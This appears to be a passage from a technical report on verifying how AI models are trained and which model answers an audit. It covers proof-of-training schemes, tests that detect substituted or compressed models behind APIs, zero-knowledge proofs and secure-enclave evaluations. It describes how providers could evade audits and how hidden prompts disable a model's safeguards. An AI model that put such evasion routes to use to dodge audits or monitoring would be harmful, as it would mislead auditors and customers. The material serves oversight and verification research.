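Developers have their own reasons to want reproducible training, such as finding bugs in expensive runs. According to *DASH* (2026), the industry is increasingly making it standard practice, even though it can reduce the speed of the attention operation by up to 37.9%. DASH recovers some of the lost speed by scheduling the work better. A developer that already trains this way could offer exact replay with little extra work, but an auditor with different chips might still get different results.

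### Training on many machines

RepOps works only on a single chip, whereas large models train on thousands. The chips have to add up their gradients at every step, and how they communicate determines the order of the additions, which affects the rounding. Splitting the model itself over a different number of chips also changes the order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) fixes this for running a model by keeping the order of addition the same however many chips share the work. *CertiSum* (2026) addresses training in a 4-bit number format, and produces identical results across hardware platforms and ways of dividing the work.

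Crashes also complicate verification. Suppose a machine fails at step 10,400 and the last checkpoint is from step 10,000. The developer restarts from there, perhaps with fewer machines, and repeats 400 steps. Unless the record includes the restart and the new arrangement of machines, an honest developer could fail the replay. The verifier also has to confirm that training resumed from the saved weights, since a developer could use the interruption to substitute others. The 400 discarded steps used computation without affecting the final model, so a rule about training compute has to specify whether they count.

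Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes that the verifier rejects any run that stops early. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could keep restarting until the random checks happened to miss its cheating. But this rule would be hard to apply to a run that lasts months, because some machines are bound to fail in that time.

Among these schemes, their tests also include the largest full training run on more than one chip. They trained a model with 2.02 billion parameters, split across two chips, and the recording added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory use. DeepSeek V3, the large model in MLPerf's training suite, has over 300 times as many parameters. Results from two chips are weak evidence about a run on thousands, where communication and crashes matter far more.

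### What a closed developer would have to reveal

| Scheme | What the developer reveals | What the scheme assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | All saved checkpoints, settings and data order, plus the data for replayed segments | Forging a record costs at least as much as training (later attacks disproved this) |
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | All data, code and checkpoints | Forgeries leave traces that the tests can detect |
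| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | Dataset, model design, settings and statistics for every step, plus checkpoints for replayed segments | The verifier is honest |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Starting model, dataset and training method, plus checkpoints for replayed segments | Most committee members are honest |
| Verde (Arun and colleagues) | The whole training program and its data, to every trainer | At least one trainer is honest |
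| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Starting and final weights, and searchable fingerprints of the data | The developer can't tamper with the recording program |

Every scheme in the table gives someone outside the company at least one full set of weights, which a closed developer wants to avoid. Training Witnesses reveals the least, since the training method can stay secret. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only fingerprints at first, then supply the data and weights on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle certify each update without revealing the data or weights, but Arun and colleagues estimate that such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they certify.

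Even full disclosure of one run provides no evidence about runs the developer didn't declare. Suppose the developer trains a second model on the 500 test items, has it write practice questions, and adds those to M's training data. M's record would be accurate, and a search for the original items would find nothing. A developer could also appear to stay below a compute threshold by not declaring some of the runs that contributed to a model.

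Finding undeclared runs means monitoring data centres instead of checking records. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that capture network traffic, with inspectors checking random samples of records that the operator has already committed to. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that running models has a property that large-scale training necessarily lacks, so inspectors could rule out secret training without seeing confidential information. Both approaches would need the operator's cooperation, and inspectors would have to know that the data centre exists.

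Verifying a training record confirms how a file of weights was produced. An auditor who can access M only over the internet still has to check whether the answers they receive come from those weights.

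## Can an auditor tell which model is answering?

An evaluation result describes only the model that produced the answers. If customers get a compressed copy of M, or M with different hidden instructions, the 85% result may not apply to what they use. The effect is hard to predict. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compressed the weights of several open models from 16 bits to 8. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU fell only from 78.2% to 77.8%, but the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2%.

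Companies that host or resell models can save money by substituting a cheaper one. Developers may also change a model without announcing it, or submit one version for testing and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena.

### Substitutes and faulty copies

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated "shadow APIs". These unofficial services resell access to well-known models, often in countries that the developer doesn't serve, and don't document where their answers come from. The team searched the code of papers from two 2024 conferences for the services' web addresses, then looked for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 services, which appeared in 187 research papers.

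They tested three of the services, chosen partly for popularity, on eight models each. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. With one method of getting around safeguards, the official model's answers had a harmfulness score of 0.90, compared with about 0.67 for the resellers' versions. A researcher who tested only a reseller's version would have underestimated the official model's risk.

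To identify the models, the team used LLMmap, a program that sends a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Of the 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a model), 11 (46%) matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right model, but loosely. Two services that claimed to sell GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

On endpoints the team set up itself, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 results should be a false alarm. But the check covered only three models, and some of the matches are odd. One service advertised as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A reseller has no obvious reason to substitute a model that costs more to use, so the fingerprint may be wrong.

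LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that lost 47 points on MedQA, at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the real model but limited its reasoning to save money. An auditor who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop.

Official hosts vary as well. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot AI, the developer of the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' hosted versions were only 61–72% similar to Moonshot's reference version on a coarse measure of tool use. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the serving bugs Anthropic disclosed in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. One bug made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Nobody had swapped the model, but a benchmark score from before the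 bugs would not have described the answers affected users got.

### Comparing answers

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models usually name their family and developer but can't reliably give their size or say whether they are compressed. Most of the models they tried also claimed to be Llama when given a hidden instruction to do so. Classifiers that recognise a model's writing style can tell model families apart, but they did no better than chance at distinguishing compressed models from the originals.

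Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024, uses the fact that a model gives different answers when asked the same question many times. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted source A and a suspect source B, and calculates

D = (average similarity of two answers from A) + (average similarity of two answers from B) − 2 × (average similarity of an answer from A and one from B)

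The usual measure of similarity is the number of positions where two answers have the same character or token. Statisticians call D the squared maximum mean discrepancy.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. A answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while B answers each half the time. Two answers from A match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from B with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. So D = 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If A and B were equally likely to answer "blue", D would be zero.

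D is never exactly zero for real samples, so the auditor needs to know how large it could be by chance. In a permutation test, the auditor mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates D, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

Later studies used 100 to 250 answers from each source per test. When Zhang and colleagues checked the test on endpoints with known models, it missed 19% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5% of endpoints with no substitution. Those substitutions replaced the whole model or switched off its reasoning. Compression is harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found that the test usually flagged smaller models stored in 8 bits only about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate.

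It can also react to trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used it on a copy of Mistral 7B hosted by Hugging Face, and it raised an alarm every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the team restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

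### Using a local copy

If M's weights are public, the auditor can run a trusted copy and use its token probabilities to learn more from each answer. Zhu and colleagues designed the Rank-based Uniformity Test for this situation:

1. Send an ordinary user's question to the suspect service once and to the local copy 100 times.
2. Score all 101 answers with the local copy. For each token in an answer, find its rank among all the tokens that the copy could have chosen there, where 1 is the most probable. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made entirely of top choices scores 0.
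3. Calculate the fraction of the local answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat with 100 questions, and check whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service is using the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones. If it is using a different model, its answers will tend to contain tokens that the local copy considers unlikely, and many of the fractions will be close to 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

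ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, and rᵢ is the i-th smallest fraction. With four questions, evenly spread fractions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the auditor gets 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 instead, ω² is about 0.61. This is above the 5% significance threshold of about 0.46, so the auditor would conclude that the models differ.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test raised an alarm as the provider's use of a substitute rose from 0% to 100% of requests, and averaged the results:

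| Substitute | Rank-based Uniformity Test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B in 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B in 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B in 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B in 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B in 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B in 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A test that produced only false alarms would score 0.05, so both methods mostly miss 8-bit compression. The rank-based test did much better, scoring at least 0.86, when the provider had added a hidden prompt to disable the model's safeguards. Its requests also look like normal traffic, which makes an audit harder for the provider to spot. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test it against a provider that knows the method.

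### Replaying the model's random choices

Both of these tests have to allow for many possible answers, because models choose their tokens partly at random. Token-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, rules out most of these answers. The software's random choices depend on a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed and has a trusted copy of the model can work out which token the provider should have chosen.

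In a common way of choosing a token, the model first gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The software multiplies a random number for each token by the temperature, adds it to the logit and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose there are three possible tokens and the temperature is 1:

| Token | Logit | Random noise | Total | Token-DiFR score if the provider claims this token |
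|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 2.4 − (−0.1) = 2.5 |

The auditor's copy picks the second token. If the provider's transcript has the first, the score is 0.3, which an unusually large rounding difference could explain. If it has the third, the score is 2.5, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The auditor caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

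Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Even a misconfigured model often matched on more than 95%, so a single token is very weak evidence. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered model gets a higher average score than an honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With 300 tokens, they detected a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B compressed to 4 bits with an AUC of 0.9993, or 0.977 when they considered only thresholds with under 1% false alarms. Smaller changes, such as compressing only the stored results that a model reuses from earlier tokens, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

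If M's weights were public, this would be a good way to check whether M produced the 500 transcripts. The auditor wouldn't have to generate new answers, because a copy of M can process a finished transcript all at once. The auditor should choose the seeds, though, because otherwise the developer could try different seeds until M happened to get each question right.

Most services don't let customers set a seed and reproduce the random numbers. An auditor can avoid this problem by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's results were close to the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but at least two of them were using an older format for the model's instructions, which probably explains much of the difference.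 A large difference from the reference therefore doesn't show that a service is worse. A dishonest provider could also evade this test by using the real model only when the temperature is zero.

### Fingerprints of activations

A provider willing to change its software can supply better evidence than tokens. While generating an answer, it can record some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers in its calculations. The auditor then runs a trusted copy of the model on the same text and compares the activations.

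TOPLOC, an earlier method that Karvonen and colleagues used for comparison, records the values and positions of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. Activation-DiFR instead multiplies the full list of activations by a random matrix that both sides know. This reduces thousands of numbers to a few, perhaps eight, while roughly preserving the distances between lists. The auditor does the same with its own activations, and the score is the distance between the two short lists.

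Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 using only two tokens. It also needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Neither method needs a shared seed.

But these fingerprints only show that someone ran the right model on the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could generate an answer with a model that needs less computation, run the real model over the finished text and submit those activations. Karvonen and colleagues reply that this would take as much computation as the provider was trying to save. They also say that processing a finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, which weakens their argument. The extra computation would matter even less to a developer trying to inflate a benchmark score, who could write 500 correct answers by any means and compute genuine activations for them. Token-DiFR would probably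 catch this, because the tokens wouldn't match the seed.

### Providers that try to avoid detection

Cai and colleagues considered how a dishonest provider might respond to audits. It could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. It could stop returning token probabilities. Or it could send a random share of requests to the substitute, which works well against tests that compare answers.

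In the colour example, suppose B sends only 20% of its requests to the substitute and the rest to the real model. B then returns "blue" 74% of the time, compared with 80% for A, and D falls from 0.18 to 0.0072. Because the difference in percentages is a fifth as large, the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from an 8-bit model with 80% from the original, Model Equality Testing flagged a difference about as often as it would by chance.

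Cai and colleagues concluded that no general software-only method works reliably against a determined provider. Token probabilities were the strongest evidence, but they vary with the software and chips, and many services don't return them. They see more promise in secure enclaves, whose hardware can attest to which model it loaded.

Researchers have since answered parts of this argument. The Rank-based Uniformity Test makes audits harder to recognise, and it performed better than Model Equality Testing when Zhu and colleagues mixed in a 4-bit model. Token-DiFR makes it harder for a provider to disguise a substitute. In one experiment, a provider adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its tokens were, on average, as probable as the original's. A test based on average probability missed the substitution, but Token-DiFR detected it.

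The best defence is probably to check ordinary requests after the provider has answered them, so it can't know which ones will be checked. If the provider uses the substitute for 5% of requests, and each answer is long enough to reveal which model wrote it, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. With a 1% false-alarm rate, they also have a 45% chance of producing a false alarm, so the auditor should recheck anything suspicious before accusing the provider. These checks require the provider to reveal its seeds and sampling code. For an uncooperative provider that returns only text, Cai and colleagues' conclusion still seems right.

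### What an outsider can test on a closed model

The stronger tests all need a trusted copy of the model, which an outside auditor of a closed model doesn't have:

| Method | What the auditor needs | Can an outsider use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted source and the suspect one | Yes, to compare two endpoints or two dates |
| Rank-based Uniformity Test | Answers, plus a local copy with token probabilities | No |
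| Token-DiFR | Transcripts, seeds, sampling code and a local copy | No |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Recorded activations and a local copy | No |

An outsider can find out whether two endpoints behave alike, or whether one endpoint behaves the same on two dates, but not whether an endpoint is running a particular set of weights.

Comparing endpoints is useful for catching dishonest resellers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with simple multiple-choice requests, such as asking for a random number or colour. Models have different favourites, so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint. The auditor calculates a p-value for each of five such questions and combines them with a formula called the Cauchy combination test:

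T = average of tan((0.5 − p) × π)

Suppose four questions don't clearly separate the models, with p-values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and a fifth has a p-value of 0.001. T is then about 63.5, which gives a combined p-value of about 0.005, so one question that clearly separates the models is enough even if the others don't.

Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across all 240 pairings of 16 models, both open and closed. With a stored fingerprint of the official service, each audit took 250 requests to the reseller and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For some models, a small change of settings also triggered an alarm, so an alarm doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model. The auditor could also falsely accuse a reseller if the developer has updated the model since the fingerprint was stored. A reseller that recognises the audit questions could pass by sending them to the real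 model.

This comparison doesn't help an auditor of M's developer much, because the official service is under suspicion too. But the auditor can record how M behaves on the day of the evaluation and keep checking whether that behavior changes.

An auditor can check whether a model has changed by tracking its token probabilities. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These fluctuate between identical requests, so the team compared averages over 24-hour periods and reported a change only if the difference was far outside the endpoint's normal range. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, which made up most of the sample. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change.

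Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. In controlled tests on small changes to open models, the method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, instead of $146. The main obstacle is access, because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities.

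A newer method from the same group, B3IT, needs only text. It relies on prompts where a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, like the "know" and "have" example from Yuan and colleagues. Normal rounding differences make the model alternate between the two tokens even at a temperature of zero. After a small change to the weights, it usually outputs the same one every time.

The auditor finds these prompts by trying many short inputs three times each and keeping the ones that give different answers. It sends five of them 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. If both tokens are equally likely, three answers to one prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. So if every prompt gives the same answer all three times, something has probably changed.

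In controlled tests, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The team monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was explained by the hosting company Together AI's announcement that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The team had selected mainly cheap endpoints, so these results provide little evidence about the most expensive closed models.

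Both methods can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is far too small to affect most benchmark scores. New chips or serving software can also set them off. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun some of the benchmark, but it is not evidence that the 85% is out of date.

More fundamentally, the absence of an alarm does not show that the service runs M. If the developer used M for the published benchmark but has served a compressed version to everyone else since the first day, the auditor's reference comes from the compressed version, and every later check will match it. The developer has the weights, so it could run Token-DiFR on its own service while the auditor chooses the prompts and seeds, but the auditor would have to trust that the developer's reference copy is M.

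## Can an evaluation be proved correct without revealing the model or the test?

Two technologies could let an auditor check M's answers without a copy of its weights. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, which anyone can check without seeing the secret numbers used. Producing one takes far more computation than the work it certifies. A secure enclave is hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which code and data it loaded. It adds fairly little computation, but the auditor has to trust the company that made the chip. Either one can keep M's weights from the auditor, but only an enclave can also keep the test items from the developer.

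### Proving that M gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof of inference works roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash commitment to M's weights. It fingerprints them in small pieces, then fingerprints the fingerprints until only one is left. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, the developer can later reveal one piece and show that it belongs to the whole.
2. It runs M on a prompt and keeps the intermediate numbers.
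3. It computes a proof that the answer follows from the prompt and the committed weights.
4. The auditor checks the proof using only the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

For M's benchmark, the developer would supply proofs for all 500 answers, and the auditor could grade the answers without further cryptography. In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues went further and proposed a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on a dataset.

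The proof is useful only if checking it takes much less work than running M. Most of M's work is matrix multiplication, which an auditor can check with an old shortcut. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the developer claims that AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The auditor picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2). B times r is (17, 23), and A times that is (63, 143). The claimed AB times r is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the claimed AB times r would be (63, 145), and the check would fail because the two results differ. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million.

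An unlucky choice of r can miss an error, so real systems draw their random numbers from an enormous range. They also use a more elaborate method, the sumcheck protocol, in which the auditor needs only a value computed from each matrix, not the matrices themselves. The developer proves that each value is consistent with the commitment.

These proofs work on whole numbers, but models normally run on rounded decimals whose values depend on the chip and the batch size. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) solves this by converting the model into an integer version in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most probable token at only 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. However, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two benchmarks. The proof would apply to M's integer version,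 not to M itself, so it would matter to customers only if the developer served them that version.

Sable does its arithmetic modulo a prime number of about 2.1 billion, so larger numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. A dishonest developer could exploit this to change a calculation and still satisfy the equations. Solberg therefore adds checks that keep every intermediate number too small to wrap.

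### How long the proofs take

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took about 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (one run of a text through the network) of a model with 13 billion parameters. In April 2026, Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, still considered such proofs prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November this was out of date, because of Sable and a system from Anthropic called FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable:

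| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 13 billion parameters | 32 billion | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Proving time | About 803 seconds per forward pass | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| What a proof covers | One forward pass | A whole reply, including random choices | By default, one token |
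| Hides the weights? | Yes | No | Yes |

If M were the size of FlashProve's test model, and the 500 items were multiple-choice questions of up to 1,024 tokens each, the proofs would take about 77 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip. Each of these questions needs only a one-token answer. For longer answers, FlashProve can check every token, but the standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. It also doesn't check random sampling or detect when someone has cut a reply short.

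Sable covers these cases. Proving 500 answers of 4,096 tokens each from a 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $32, or 6.4 cents per answer, and take 13 hours on one chip. But the longest text in its tests had 16,384 tokens, and an agent's transcript can be much longer. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights completely, so for now Sable suits open models.

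FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can cover at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that has no such limit and hides the weights with fresh random numbers in every proof. This design needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model with 401 billion parameters.

Faster methods check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a protocol that commits to all of a 7-billion-parameter model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the network. zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same model. But the faster protocol shows the auditor only a tiny part of each computation, and the developer has to reveal the weights on the path.

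Faster proofs won't hide the test items, because the developer still has to run M on them. In principle, fully homomorphic encryption would let the developer run M on encrypted test items without reading them, but Bicakci says current methods are several orders of magnitude away from being practical for language models.

### How an enclave attests to its software

An enclave can keep both sides' secrets because neither side can look inside it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. A separate, temporary key encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and the chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.

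When the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the next layer before handing over control. The enclave also creates a new pair of encryption keys. Before sending any test items, the auditor sends the enclave a random number, and the chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the new public key and the random number. The random number shows that the report is new, and the public key lets the auditor encrypt the test items so that only this enclave can read them.

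An auditor can't interpret a measurement without knowing which software it belongs to. The best solution is to make the software public and ensure that its build process produces exactly the same file every time. Anyone can then rebuild it and compare fingerprints, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are secret, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

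A graphics chip (GPU) needs its own attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Nvidia GPU signs a report on its state, which the verifier compares with Nvidia's list of approved measurements. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

A genuine attestation doesn't guarantee that the software inside the enclave is safe. For example, if the software allows remote logins, an administrator can log in and copy the data. Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators of Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, can do this by default. In their design, the enclave releases decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and the operating system can't copy the application's memory.

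### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) apply this technology to benchmarks. Their procedure for M would be:

1. If M is too large for the audit enclave, a separate enclave compresses it and signs a record linking the fingerprints of the two versions.
2. The developer and the auditor each check a fresh enclave's attestation. The developer then sends it M in encrypted form, and the auditor sends it the test items and the code that runs and grades them.
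3. The enclave runs the model and the auditor's code in a sandbox, so that neither can interfere with the software that takes the fingerprints.
4. It signs a record of the result and the fingerprints of the model, code and items, and publishes this in a public log.
5. When a customer connects later, another enclave loads a model and compares its fingerprint with the one in the log. If they differ, it stops. If they match, it signs a record with every answer, linking the answer to the audited model and its score.

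The last step identifies the weights themselves, which the statistical identity tests can't do for a closed model. It also protects a developer from deploying the wrong version by accident.

For their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which meant using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. They compressed the model to 4 bits to save memory and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared this with runs outside an enclave:

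| | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Processing 100,000 tokens takes 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with enclaves could reduce the overhead to around five times.

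The compression step is a weak point because the design lets a developer deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, which it treats as a valid approximation. In the prototype, the compressed model was 7.5 points less accurate than the full one, partly because it also had less room for context. The signed record would be accurate, but customers would see the score of a worse model than the one they were using.

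### Double-blind evaluations

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined ran the first trial of a GPU enclave for an evaluation between two organisations, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential test. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the rest of the time went on writing, reviewing and approving the code. Both sides could see the model's design, which a developer of a closed model wouldn't accept.

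On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Two organisations separately tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a nonprofit, took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

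AILuminate is a good benchmark for this purpose. According to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), the benchmark's first version had 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories, and MLCommons keeps some in reserve to replace others that models may have seen. The prompts AVERI used came from this reserve, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, so safety was another reason to keep them private.

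OpenMined's PySyft software managed the process. Trask and colleagues give the general procedure:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its test. One of them rents the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a fake version of its model or test for the other to practise with.
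4. Each party uploads its real files and code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, provided that software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list.
6. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

The blacking-out in step 5 is possible because even a secret model is built from public operators. If every function on the list can only do calculations, such as adding two matrices, no arrangement of them can send the test items over the internet.

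Neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI decrypted the responses, and its staff graded them. The enclave's attestation could therefore cover how the model produced the responses, but not how AVERI graded them.

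Trask and colleagues don't report any scores. The pilot is evidence that organisations with real secrets can agree to and complete a procedure like this, but it gives the public no information about how safe the model is.

They cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% extra computation but didn't measure it themselves. Schambach and colleagues tested a newer H200 chip running Llama 3.1 8B and found that turning on the security features reduced tokens per second by 63% for single requests and by 35% for batches of 64. The model was small, and the loss shrank as the batches grew, so large models may lose less. A 63% loss would hardly matter for 500 test items, but it would matter for a developer that served every customer from an enclave. As in 2024, the double-blind evaluations mainly took up people's time, now for legal agreements as well as code review.

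The pilot also fell short of the ideal procedure. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only public functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build process uses private signing keys.

A bigger concern is that Google owned both the model and the cloud servers, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that a cloud company has little reason to spy on its customers and would need a chip maker's help to do it. Here, Google was also the developer that the test items were meant to be hidden from. It would still have had to get around Intel's and Nvidia's hardware protections to read the prompts, and there is no sign that it tried. But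 a future evaluation would be more convincing if it ran on another company's servers and someone independent checked the attestation.

### Weaknesses of secure hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Some attacks use side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long an operation takes. Others deliberately cause faults, or trick the processor into treating two memory addresses as the same place. If the secret numbers in the chip leak, an attacker can sign false attestations, so a signature no longer shows that a real enclave ran anything. Schambach and colleagues don't promise to stop side-channel attacks, though the software they build on defends against several.

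Manufacturers fix many of these flaws with updates. The signed report includes the chip's firmware version, so an auditor can reject an enclave that lacks the latest fixes. Trask and colleagues argue in their account of the 2024 pilot that past attacks have made processor enclaves more mature and better trusted. They add that the closed part of the firmware is the same for every user, so a cloud company can't use it to target one victim.

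Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which records the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD processors, including keys used to sign Intel's attestations. The two companies replied that their products aren't designed to stop such physical attacks. That is a fair answer for a customer whose cloud provider has no interest in the data, but it is less reassuring when the developer being audited owns the building that houses the servers.

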